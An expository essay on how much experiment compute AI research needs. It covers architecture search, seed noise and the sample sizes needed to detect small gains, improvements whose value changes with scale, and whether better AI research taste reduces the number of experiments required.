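In the late 2010s, many researchers tried to automate the choice of a model's design. Early architecture search programs trained thousands of proposed designs separately, which took enormous amounts of compute. Weight sharing removed the need for most of that compute. Researchers trained one large network that contained all the candidate designs as parts, then scored each design with the weights it inherited from that network. ENAS, a leading method of this kind, reduced the compute needed about a thousandfold.

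The inherited weights are a compromise between many designs, so a design that does well with them may not be the best after training on its own. ENAS also used a second network that learned which designs to propose, but it was unclear how much this search contributed. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared ENAS with random search on two standard problems, one with text and one with images. Random search that stopped poor candidates early did at least as well on both.

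Random search with weight sharing did better still, and on the text problem it gave the best result of any architecture search so far. Weight sharing therefore helped, but the elaborate method for choosing designs apparently added little. Li and Talwalkar also found that other published results in the field were hard to reproduce, so it is hard to say how much the more complex methods achieved. When most designs in a search are good, almost any method will find a good one, as in Flamant and colleagues' search for the best layers to connect in two language models.

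### What the savings paid for

Teams can combine these methods. Trying 64 settings on a full-size model takes 64 times the compute of the final run. If a small model takes 1% as much compute to train, the same search takes 0.64 times the compute of the final run, and successive halving, as in the example above, cuts that to 0.04 times. After that, even a perfect method for choosing settings could save only another 4% of the final run's compute.

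Budgets have grown nevertheless. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 was nearly twice that of 2024, and the Allen Institute used ten times as many GPU-hours to develop Olmo 3 as to develop its earlier models. Much of this compute went to testing new designs, data mixtures and training stages, for which researchers have no equivalent of muP.

Researchers also seem to run more tests when each one takes less compute. For example, the second *Predictable Scale* study used the formula from the first instead of a 64-run grid for each model. With full grids, it would have taken about 190 million GPU-hours instead of 3 million, so without the formula the researchers would probably not have attempted it. Hugging Face recommends making ablations fast so that a team can test more hypotheses. It also advises against exhaustive grids and against testing every new design that comes out,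 because even a perfect ablation wastes compute if the choice doesn't matter.

Cheaper tests may not have caused the larger budgets, because AI companies also had more money and chips and would probably have spent more on experiments anyway. With a fixed supply of GPUs, halving the GPU time each test needs would double the number of tests researchers could run, but it would probably not double their progress, because they tend to test their most promising ideas first.

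## Why some testing cannot be avoided: chance variation and changes with scale

Better methods can reduce the number and size of runs, but two things limit these reductions. Training results vary by chance, so a small gain becomes visible only over many runs. Some changes also do little for small models and a lot for large ones, or the reverse, and repeating a test on a small model does not correct for that.

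### How many runs a small gain takes

Suppose a team wants to know whether a change raises a model's benchmark score. It trains n models with the change and n without, all with different seeds, and compares the averages. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A common rule is to accept the change only if a useless one would produce so large a difference, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The difference then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing this test (80% power), the true gain δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives the number of runs per variant:

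n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

with z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84. If seeds vary by 0.5 points and the true gain is 0.2, the team needs about 98 runs per variant, or 196 in total. At the roughly 300 GPU-hours of Hugging Face's standard test, that is 59,000 GPU-hours, more than a third of what all the ablations and debugging for SmolLM3 took. A gain of 0.1 points would need four times as many runs.

The team can avoid most of these runs by using each seed twice, once with the change and once without. Both models in a pair start from the same parameters and read the text in the same order, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the luck. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.8, about 20 pairs are enough.

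*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how well pairing runs can work. The researchers tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from training on artificial sequences before ordinary text. With three seeds, the baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains within each pair were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. This implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the paired scores, although three seeds are too few for a good estimate. On a grammar test, the effect in the same pairs ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so even with pairing the researchers could not tell whether the method helped.

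### How much language models vary

Chance often shifts scores by more than the 0.5 points in this example. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that changing only the random seed can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. A published gain of 2 points at that size may therefore be due to chance.

Averages over many benchmarks vary less than scores on single benchmarks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training with three different sets of text. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, though scores on one test ranged from 73.8 to 75.1. Repeating the whole run would probably have produced more variation.

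A few runs are enough to detect a large difference. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model on text from each, using five random seeds per method. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the better text scored higher than the best run on the other.

Occasionally a training run goes wrong altogether. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent, but two of the ten models at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusual scores. A team that tested a new idea only once, with one of those seeds, could have misjudged it.

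Training a finished model further can be noisier still. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation of their results between seeds was mostly 1 to 3 points, but reached 6.9 on programming. With a standard deviation of 2, detecting a gain of 1 point takes 63 runs per variant.

A longer test does not remove this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used 1,000 test questions, which gave a margin of error of 3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large. A team can reduce the noise without more training only when the test itself is the main source of it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when the same models were run repeatedly on the same mathematics tests, because the models choose words partly at random and two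 of the tests had only 30 and 40 questions. Repeating such a test and averaging the scores is much cheaper than training another model.

Even measuring the noise takes a lot of compute for larger models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which used repeated runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, advises researchers to trust an improvement only if it exceeds the variation between seeds. Ten runs of a model that size, on 210 billion tokens each, would take about 100,000 GPU-hours at the speed of Hugging Face's tests.

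### Choosing among many options

The more options a team compares, the more likely the highest score is to be partly luck. If a team tries 20 useless changes once each, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best will on average score 0.9 points above its true level. A team that simply keeps the highest-scoring change will mistake this luck for progress, as some AI agents have done.

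Statisticians have worked out a minimum for the number of runs it takes to find the best option. Any method that must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the true scores are, needs on average at least

total runs ≥ 2σ² × ln(1 / 2.4ε) × Σ 1/Δ²

Here Δ is the gap between each option and the best one or, for the best option, the gap to the runner-up. The bound assumes independent, normally distributed noise. It holds even for methods that drop weak options early.

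Suppose there are ten options, where the second best scores 0.2 points below the best and the other eight score a full point below it. The top two contribute 25 each to the sum and the other eight contribute 1 each, for a total of 58. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 5%, the minimum is about 61 runs. A researcher who could discard the eight poor options without testing them would save only about 8 runs. With 98 poor options, the minimum would be about 157 runs, and discarding them would save about 104. Research taste therefore saves many runs when there are very many bad ideas to discard, but few when most of the runs are needed to tell two good ideas apart.

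A sensible researcher might accept some risk of picking the worse of two good options. If the team trains each option once and picks the higher score, it will be right 61% of the time, or 74% with five runs each, and a wrong choice loses only 0.2 points. The bound also assumes that the researcher knows nothing about the options at the start, so someone who can predict their effects from theory or earlier projects may need fewer runs.

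Better measurement can also reduce the number of runs needed. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks where scores varied most across these models were largely those where a single model's score fluctuated near the end of training. A team can therefore estimate the noise from one run and reduce it by averaging the model's last few scores.

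Heineman and colleagues also tried scoring models by the probability they assign to correct answers, instead of by the number of questions they answer correctly. They checked how often the better of two data sets for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Scoring by probability raised this share from 77% to 84% for an average of 30 benchmarks, and from 42% to 88% for an average of mathematics tests. Magnusson and colleagues had found no such benefit for mathematics, probably because they still judged the large models by how many problems they solved. Heineman and colleagues used probability for both sizes, so their result does not establish that small models can be used to predict which large model will solve more problems.

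A steadier measure, such as loss, can also be misleading. Allen-Zhu warns that some designs reach a low loss early by memorizing quickly but reason poorly. He instead trains small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one ability, such as following a chain of links between items. These tasks show clear differences between designs with little compute, but researchers still have to check that the differences matter for real text.

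More capable researchers could use these methods better than people do, but they could not remove the remaining noise. Testing ten small changes together would help them detect a combined gain, but it would not show which changes had caused it. If a design is already good and most remaining improvements are small, each one takes more runs to confirm.

### When the answer changes with size

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study, estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this reduction to specific improvements. They expressed each improvement's effect as a compute multiplier, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same benefit.

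They first ran ablations on a small Transformer, the design behind most language models. Most changes had a multiplier below 2. All the tested changes together had a multiplier of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Including estimates from other research for improvements they did not test, the total was still below 100.

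The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The part of the loss that more compute can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. For an LSTM trained with compute C, the Transformer's multiplier therefore grows as

multiplier ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

The gain from switching from the LSTM to the original Transformer nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. The fitted curves give a multiplier of about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 50 at 10¹⁹. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, and estimate a multiplier of 352.

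They attribute another factor of 3.7 to correcting the 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues. Developers who followed that law would have made large models too big and trained them on too little text. Later research traced the error partly to the small models used to derive the law. Following the law did little harm at that size, but the waste grew with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it, measured in doublings. Improvements that worked about equally well at every size contributed a factor of only 2.6. In this account, much of the apparently steady progress from new algorithms came from two old ones, whose benefit grew as companies used more compute.

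The estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, fewer than 600 GPU-hours, and Epoch AI criticizes extending such small runs by five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were 25% larger. Better settings for large LSTMs could also narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found almost no change in scaling exponents, but it inferred this from published models that differed in many ways at once. The direct comparison is better evidence that the Transformer scales better, but it does not establish exactly how much better.

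Some improvements lose their value with scale. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on either 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text or one of five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Filtering helped the smallest models. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text, because the junk did them little harm and they could learn from the useful text that the filters had removed.

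A company that tested filters only on small models could therefore choose the wrong one for a very large model. For web text as a whole, current training runs are still far below the scale at which this would matter. From experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text could become the best choice for a 240-trillion-token collection at about 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times the compute used for Grok 3. Companies might be able to find such reversals with little compute by using the same method. The researchers reduced the amount of text along with the size of the models, so that each model read the same text many times, as a future company with more compute than data might have to do.

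Both kinds of change complicate comparisons made at a single small size. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined model designs and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the multiplier was 12 for better data and 3.7 for better models. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models and that their runs were probably too small to capture some of the gains from design. Better models could therefore have the larger multiplier at the size of a commercial model.

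### How much compute past discoveries took

Even a valuable improvement that works best at large scale can be discovered with little compute, as the Transformer was. For his list of 36 innovations, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original papers. The experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a seventh of one of Hugging Face's standard tests. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already large enough to notice in small models.

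Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, later ones took more, with the total rising by a factor of 2.5 a year. The seven that took more than 10²³ FLOP, or over 110,000 GPU-hours at the speed of Hugging Face's tests, all date from 2022 or later. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they did the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers did not have to train whole models to check them. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among chips, needed hardware with roughly the speed of 50 H100s.

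Barnett estimates that a government cap limiting researchers to eight H100s would have blocked about half of the innovations he studied. He concludes that compute caps alone would probably not have slowed progress dramatically, especially since researchers could have used less compute or run their chips for longer.

His totals leave out failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed the innovations in large models. He also counts every innovation equally, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the gains. If his trend continues, the median innovation that needs significant compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. The chips that OpenAI used for R&D at the end of 2025 could supply that in under an hour and a half. A company of that size has enough compute for the original experiments, and failed ideas and tests at larger scale probably use more compute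 than those experiments do.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is more pessimistic about progress with fixed compute. He divides improvements into those that help at every size and those that help mainly at large scale. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, his team measured a combined multiplier of 3.5 for three improvements that help at every size. He contrasts this with a multiplier of 10 to 50 or more for the Transformer at large scale, and guesses that improvements that depend on scale account for about 99% of past gains. He argues that researchers need large amounts of compute to find and verify these improvements, so automated researchers with a fixed supply would have trouble setting off rapid growth.

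Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments take place at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which may be enough to reveal improvements that depend on scale. But those companies could keep running experiments of that size with a fixed supply of chips, so this reply weakens his argument about them. His argument is stronger for groups that have never had that much compute. His team also tested only one model size and relied partly on earlier papers to decide which improvements depend on scale.

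### Gains that carried over

Many improvements found in small models have worked in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, including better ways to represent word order and to keep signals at a stable size. The two had almost the same scaling exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so the benefit changed little with model size over the range they tested.

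The optimizer Muon is a more recent example. It treats the adjustments to a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out their strength in different directions, so that a few directions do not dominate each step. Keller Jordan developed it in 2024 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. In 2025, Beren Millidge noted in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Muon was starting to displace AdamW, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Muon's advantage may still shrink as models grow, as Wen and colleagues found for optimizers of this kind, although rescaling the settings may prevent that.

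Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks led him to a new component that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. The component also helped some designs in his noisy 1.3-billion-parameter runs on real text. Early results from models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, agreed closely with the small tests.

Researchers can often tell whether a gain grows or shrinks with scale by testing models of several sizes. The Transformer's steeper curve was visible below 30 million parameters, and Mohri and colleagues saw the benefit of filtering disappear in models with fewer than a billion. A team choosing a design may only need to predict which option will perform best, and that is easier than predicting the size of the gain.

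A ladder is least useful for improvements that have no effect until a model reaches a certain ability. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason with reinforcement learning would have been a waste of time, even though the method became very important for much larger models. It also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. In such cases, researchers have to test the method near the size at which they will use it.

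Such tests may need fewer repetitions, because the effect is larger. By the sample-size formula, a gain three times as large takes a ninth as many runs to detect, though each run costs more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar point about discovery, arguing that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM with today's compute. It also argues that the multiplier of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assume for mixture-of-experts models is too low. It cites estimates of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in another, both growing with scale.

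It is harder to say what this means for progress with fixed compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which algorithms of quality A help only as far as training compute T allows:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until compute grows. The paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern: researchers may have concentrated on algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they might look for different algorithms. Forethought adds that the latest growth in compute may already have made possible many improvements that nobody has found yet. Past data cannot show how many there are, because no leading company has had to work for long without more compute.

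## Whether a more capable researcher needs fewer experiments

Because results vary by chance, even a very capable researcher needs a minimum amount of compute to confirm a good idea. But most of the ideas that researchers test are not good. Andrej Karpathy's coding agent, for example, found only 20 improvements in 700 experiments. If a better researcher can recognize some of the failures in advance and skip them, the same GPUs will produce more improvements. It is unclear how much a researcher can foresee and how much that would speed up progress.

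### The hit rate

If a share p of the tested ideas work, and each test is independent of the others, then on average

tests per success = 1 / p

| Hit rate | Average tests per success | Tests for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (Karpathy's agent) | 35 | 104 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who raises the hit rate from 5% to 20% needs a quarter as many tests per success, five on average instead of 20. Perfect foresight would reduce the number to one, so better judgment can cut the number of tests by at most a factor of 20 from a 5% hit rate, or a factor of five from 20%.

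The saving in compute is smaller if each success also needs a larger run to confirm it. Suppose a first test takes 300 GPU-hours and the confirmation takes 3,000. At a 5% hit rate, each success takes an average of 20 × 300 + 3,000 = 9,000 GPU-hours. With perfect foresight it would still take 3,300, which reduces compute by a factor of 2.7.

A forecaster that makes mistakes can still save many experiments. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ideas would work, and a forecaster judges 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones correctly. It approves 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so about 17% of the approved ideas work, and finding a success takes about six tests instead of 20. The forecaster also rejects ten good ideas, which matters little if new ideas are easy to generate.

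### When taste finds larger improvements

The factor of 20 counts successes and ignores their size, and the optimists' case rests on size. The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found sped up training by 11% together, or about 0.5% each. Doubling the speed would take about 133 changes of that size, and at the same hit rate about 4,650 experiments. A researcher who thought of a single change that doubled the speed, and saw its value, could get there in one test. What matters is

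progress per test = hit rate × average size of a success

and the second factor has no obvious ceiling.

How far it can rise depends on how the sizes of possible improvements are distributed. Suppose a researcher foresees every gain perfectly and runs only the best of many ideas. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the best idea is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 ideas, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000, so extra ideas soon add little. If the distribution has a heavy tail, in which the share of ideas with a gain above x falls as 1/x², the best gain roughly triples each time the number of ideas rises tenfold. The history reconstructed by Gundlach and colleagues looks more like the heavy tail, since most changes had a multiplier below 2 and two accounted for most of the progress. But those two owed much of their value to later growth in compute, which a researcher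 choosing among small tests could not have counted on.

Foresight also can only select from ideas that someone has already had. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much perfect selection improves results when the ideas stay the same. Their research agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine learning tasks, and it wrote 15 candidate programs at every step. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the agent scored 0.684 when it ran one candidate picked at random, and 0.759 when an "oracle" ran all 15 and picked the best. Only the running time of the oracle's pick counted toward the 24 hours.

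Even with perfect foresight about the next step, the agent fell well short of the best published results. A language model that only read the candidates scored 0.711, and one that could also run small pilot experiments scored 0.729. Both matched the random picker's final score after about 15 hours, more than a third less time than the random picker took. A more capable researcher would presumably also write better candidates, which the oracle could not supply.

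### Predicting which idea will work

Several research groups have tested whether AI models can predict which of two ideas is better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which won on most of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took pairs from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compared complete programs that AI agents had written for data science competitions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used proposals for AI safety research. Nobody ran those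 proposals, so answers were scored against the preferences of experienced researchers.

Guessing would give 50% in every row:

| Source | Pairs | Humans | Best untrained model | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, all fields | 1,585 | not tested | about 52% | 77.0% |
| Wen and colleagues, language models only | 45 | 48.9% | not given | 64.4% |
| Mule and colleagues | 869 | not tested | 61.1% | 77.1% |
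| Zheng and colleagues | 18,438 | not tested | 61.5% | not tested |
| Baig and colleagues | 92 | 77% | 60% | not tested |

The human score of 48.9% is from five specialists, whose majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs. Each spent about nine minutes per pair. The trained model was right on 29, and picking the best specialist for each topic after the fact gives 27. This is good evidence that experts find the task hard, but only weak evidence that the model is better at it. The researchers in *TASTE* did much better, but they were predicting one another's opinions.

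A model could also score well because it had access to the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they limited the search to older papers. They also tested the model on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Guessing would do that well about one time in twelve, so this check is encouraging but too small to be conclusive. The model was not simply picking newer ideas, and adding famous labs' names to the losing ideas did not mislead it.

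Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both the training set and the test set, but both sets covered the same years, so the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. They report that the skill carried over to a separate set of recent results from other fields. This risk was smaller for Zheng and colleagues, because agents had newly written all the programs. Their models did better with a description of the competition's data (61.3%) than with the code alone (56.7%), and a description of the wrong data did not help.

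Running two programs is also an imperfect way to tell which is better. Zheng and colleagues found that scores on held-back practice data identified the better program on the final test only 72.2% of the time. The untrained model's 61.5% is about halfway between guessing and running the programs on the practice data. The model did worse with more options, picking the best of five programs 31% of the time, against 20% by chance.

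For the optimists' case, predicting the size of a gain matters more than predicting which of two ideas wins. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight small competition tasks. Five models then predicted the new scores. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained 49% of the variance in their size. If gains follow a normal distribution, the idea it ranks highest brings on average √0.49, or 70%, of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured relative to the average idea.

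Bansal and colleagues say that all five models underestimated large changes, but an unsure forecaster should make cautious predictions. By their figures, the actual changes were about 80% as large as Opus 5.5 predicted, so its predictions were slightly too bold. The study has no human baseline, and the researchers ran each change only once, so some of the unexplained variance is due to chance.

The same experiment shows how much the hit rate depends on the task. When asked for improvements, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 52%. At an 88% hit rate, a researcher with perfect foresight could skip only the 12% of tests that fail. The programs the models were asked to improve started near the middle of public leaderboards, where improvements are easy to find. A company trying to improve its best model probably has a far lower hit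 rate.

Models seem to judge their own research plans less well. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven new papers on language technology and proposed 415 small experiments. They estimated each experiment's probability of passing a threshold they had set, and ranked the proposals. Other AI agents then attempted all the experiments. The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from assuming the same pass rate for every experiment. AI auditors most valued the experiment that the proposer had ranked first in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that a model had written down first did about as well, so the ranking added little or nothing. This study has no human baseline either.

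Some models can also predict whether a program will crash. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict what a machine learning program would print, including error messages. It was right for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best model without this training. Such predictions could save a lot of debugging. If Kyutai is typical, they would save less compute, because its discarded runs took about 10% of the total.

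### Taste measured in GPU-hours

A good forecast is useful only if it leads to better results for the same compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight tasks, such as selecting training data and training small language models. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. A model that matches the baseline score in half the GPU-hours has a multiplier of 2.

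Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. These results are the most direct evidence so far that a more capable researcher needs less experiment compute. They apply to experiments done one after another, where each can build on the last, and the saving may differ for a company that runs thousands at once.

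The tasks also had clear scores that came back quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the human baseline still came from experts who had seen the scores, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, whereas the best human experts measured early on how much results varied between runs and later ignored gains smaller than that variation.

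None of this saving came from new inventions. An AI judge compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature and found no new components. It also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, or in the human submissions. Better models more often combined or modified known methods, while weaker ones mostly tuned settings. *TasteVal* therefore shows that better choices among familiar ideas save compute, but it does not test whether better taste would lead to an invention comparable to the Transformer.

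### How forecasters extend taste beyond humans

The scenario *AI 2027*, quoted in *TastyBench*, claimed that hardware and waiting times would make returns diminish sharply unless AI got better at choosing experiments. The same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, later built this idea into its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that superhuman research taste drives the further acceleration in the *AI Futures Model* once AI can do the research itself.

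The model measures taste in standard deviations of human ability. A researcher three standard deviations above the median finds ideas about 3.7 times as good, and the model extends the same relation to AI:

taste multiplier = 3.7^(z / 3)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the median. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.55, so an AI at z = 6 would have a multiplier of about 14 and one at z = 9 about 50. The model also sets an upper limit on taste, which lowers the values far above the human range.

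If the median researcher has a hit rate of 5%, a multiplier of 3.7 could come from a hit rate of 18.5%. A multiplier of 50 would need a hit rate of 250%, which is impossible, so an AI that good would have to find larger improvements too.

There is little evidence for the formula. Its developers used survey answers from 12 people to check whether each standard deviation is worth about the same within the human range, and they advise treating those answers with great caution. Beyond the best humans, the formula is an extrapolation, because there is nobody to survey.

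Jaffe and Sherburn measured how fast AI gains taste, which had also been a matter of judgement. In the version of the model they used, taste doubled with about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability. In their data since December 2025, it doubled every 4.6 points. With the faster rate, the chance that improving taste alone would make progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Before December 2025, taste doubled every 15.7 points, which would have lowered the chance and moved the date later, so the result depends on less than a year of data.

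### How much a mind can infer from little data

These forecasts reflect an older dispute about whether a sufficiently capable mind needs many observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message* imagines a world with an average IQ of 140 whose people study a message sent through the changing brightness of stars. He argues that Einstein used evidence better than other physicists but still very wastefully, and that a large team examining every bit of such a message could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. In his view, a superintelligence might think of general relativity after seeing a few frames of a falling apple.

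Critics replied that many different laws would fit a few frames, because the frames contain no evidence that the speed of light is constant or that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Thinking of the right hypothesis is a large part of the work, but choosing between hypotheses that all fit the existing data takes more data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also listed limits on what intelligence can do, including the speed of the physical world, missing data and systems too complex to predict. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He argued that intelligence finds ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing better experiments.

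Yudkowsky's view should fit machine learning better than it fits biology. Researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, and they can copy an experiment exactly and record everything that happens inside it. The main items left on Amodei's list are the time and compute that training takes and the complexity of the trained model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether language models predict experimental results better with more reasoning or with more data. They collected 2,653 experiments, which had taken 171,862 GPU-hours, and had the models predict how much various changes would help. They scored the predictions by how well their ranking of the changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For experiments on a 100-million-parameter language model, raising Claude Opus 5 from low to maximum reasoning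 effort improved its score from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it records of earlier experiments, at low effort, improved the score to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models scored higher with the records than the strongest did without them.

For today's models, then, more data improves prediction far more than more thinking does. *TasteVal* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Forcing Opus 5.0 to think longer between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient in GPU-hours, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no improvement. Neither result refutes Yudkowsky's claim, which is about minds far more capable than these models.

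There is support for his weaker claim, that a better mind gets more from the same evidence. Given identical records, the language model scored 0.90, while two standard statistical methods scored 0.78 and 0.67. Past experiments can also replace some new ones. In a test on five pretraining setups, the model's average score rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when it had records from the other four setups but none from the one being tested. When the model had to choose three of 16 changes to run, those records roughly halved the average loss from missing the best one. A company with years of logs, including failed experiments, could probably save more runs this way than a new company could.

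### Harder ideas, surprising results and more tests

Good ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the hit rate falls from 20% to 5%, a researcher who becomes four times as good at choosing experiments still needs five tests per success, the same as before. Optimists can reply that better choices save more experiments when the hit rate is low, and that larger models and new training stages open up areas where easy improvements remain. In *TasteVal*, better models did keep finding improvements for longer. After 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still made progress, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But the leading models' final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their speed has recently increased.

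Another objection is that results surprise even experts, as the 48.9% in Wen and colleagues' test suggests. But predictions can be useful without being perfect, and they are improving. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and used repeated runs to estimate how much error was unavoidable. The best models had closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the unavoidable error, and they would close 90% of it by late 2030 if the current trend continues.

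The value of an experiment also depends partly on how uncertain its result is. A test that is 95% certain to pass provides 0.29 bits of information on average, while one with even odds provides a full bit. The models in *rTaste* tended to choose safer experiments first. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. A researcher who chooses safe experiments can raise the hit rate but learn less, so a high hit rate is not always a sign of good taste.

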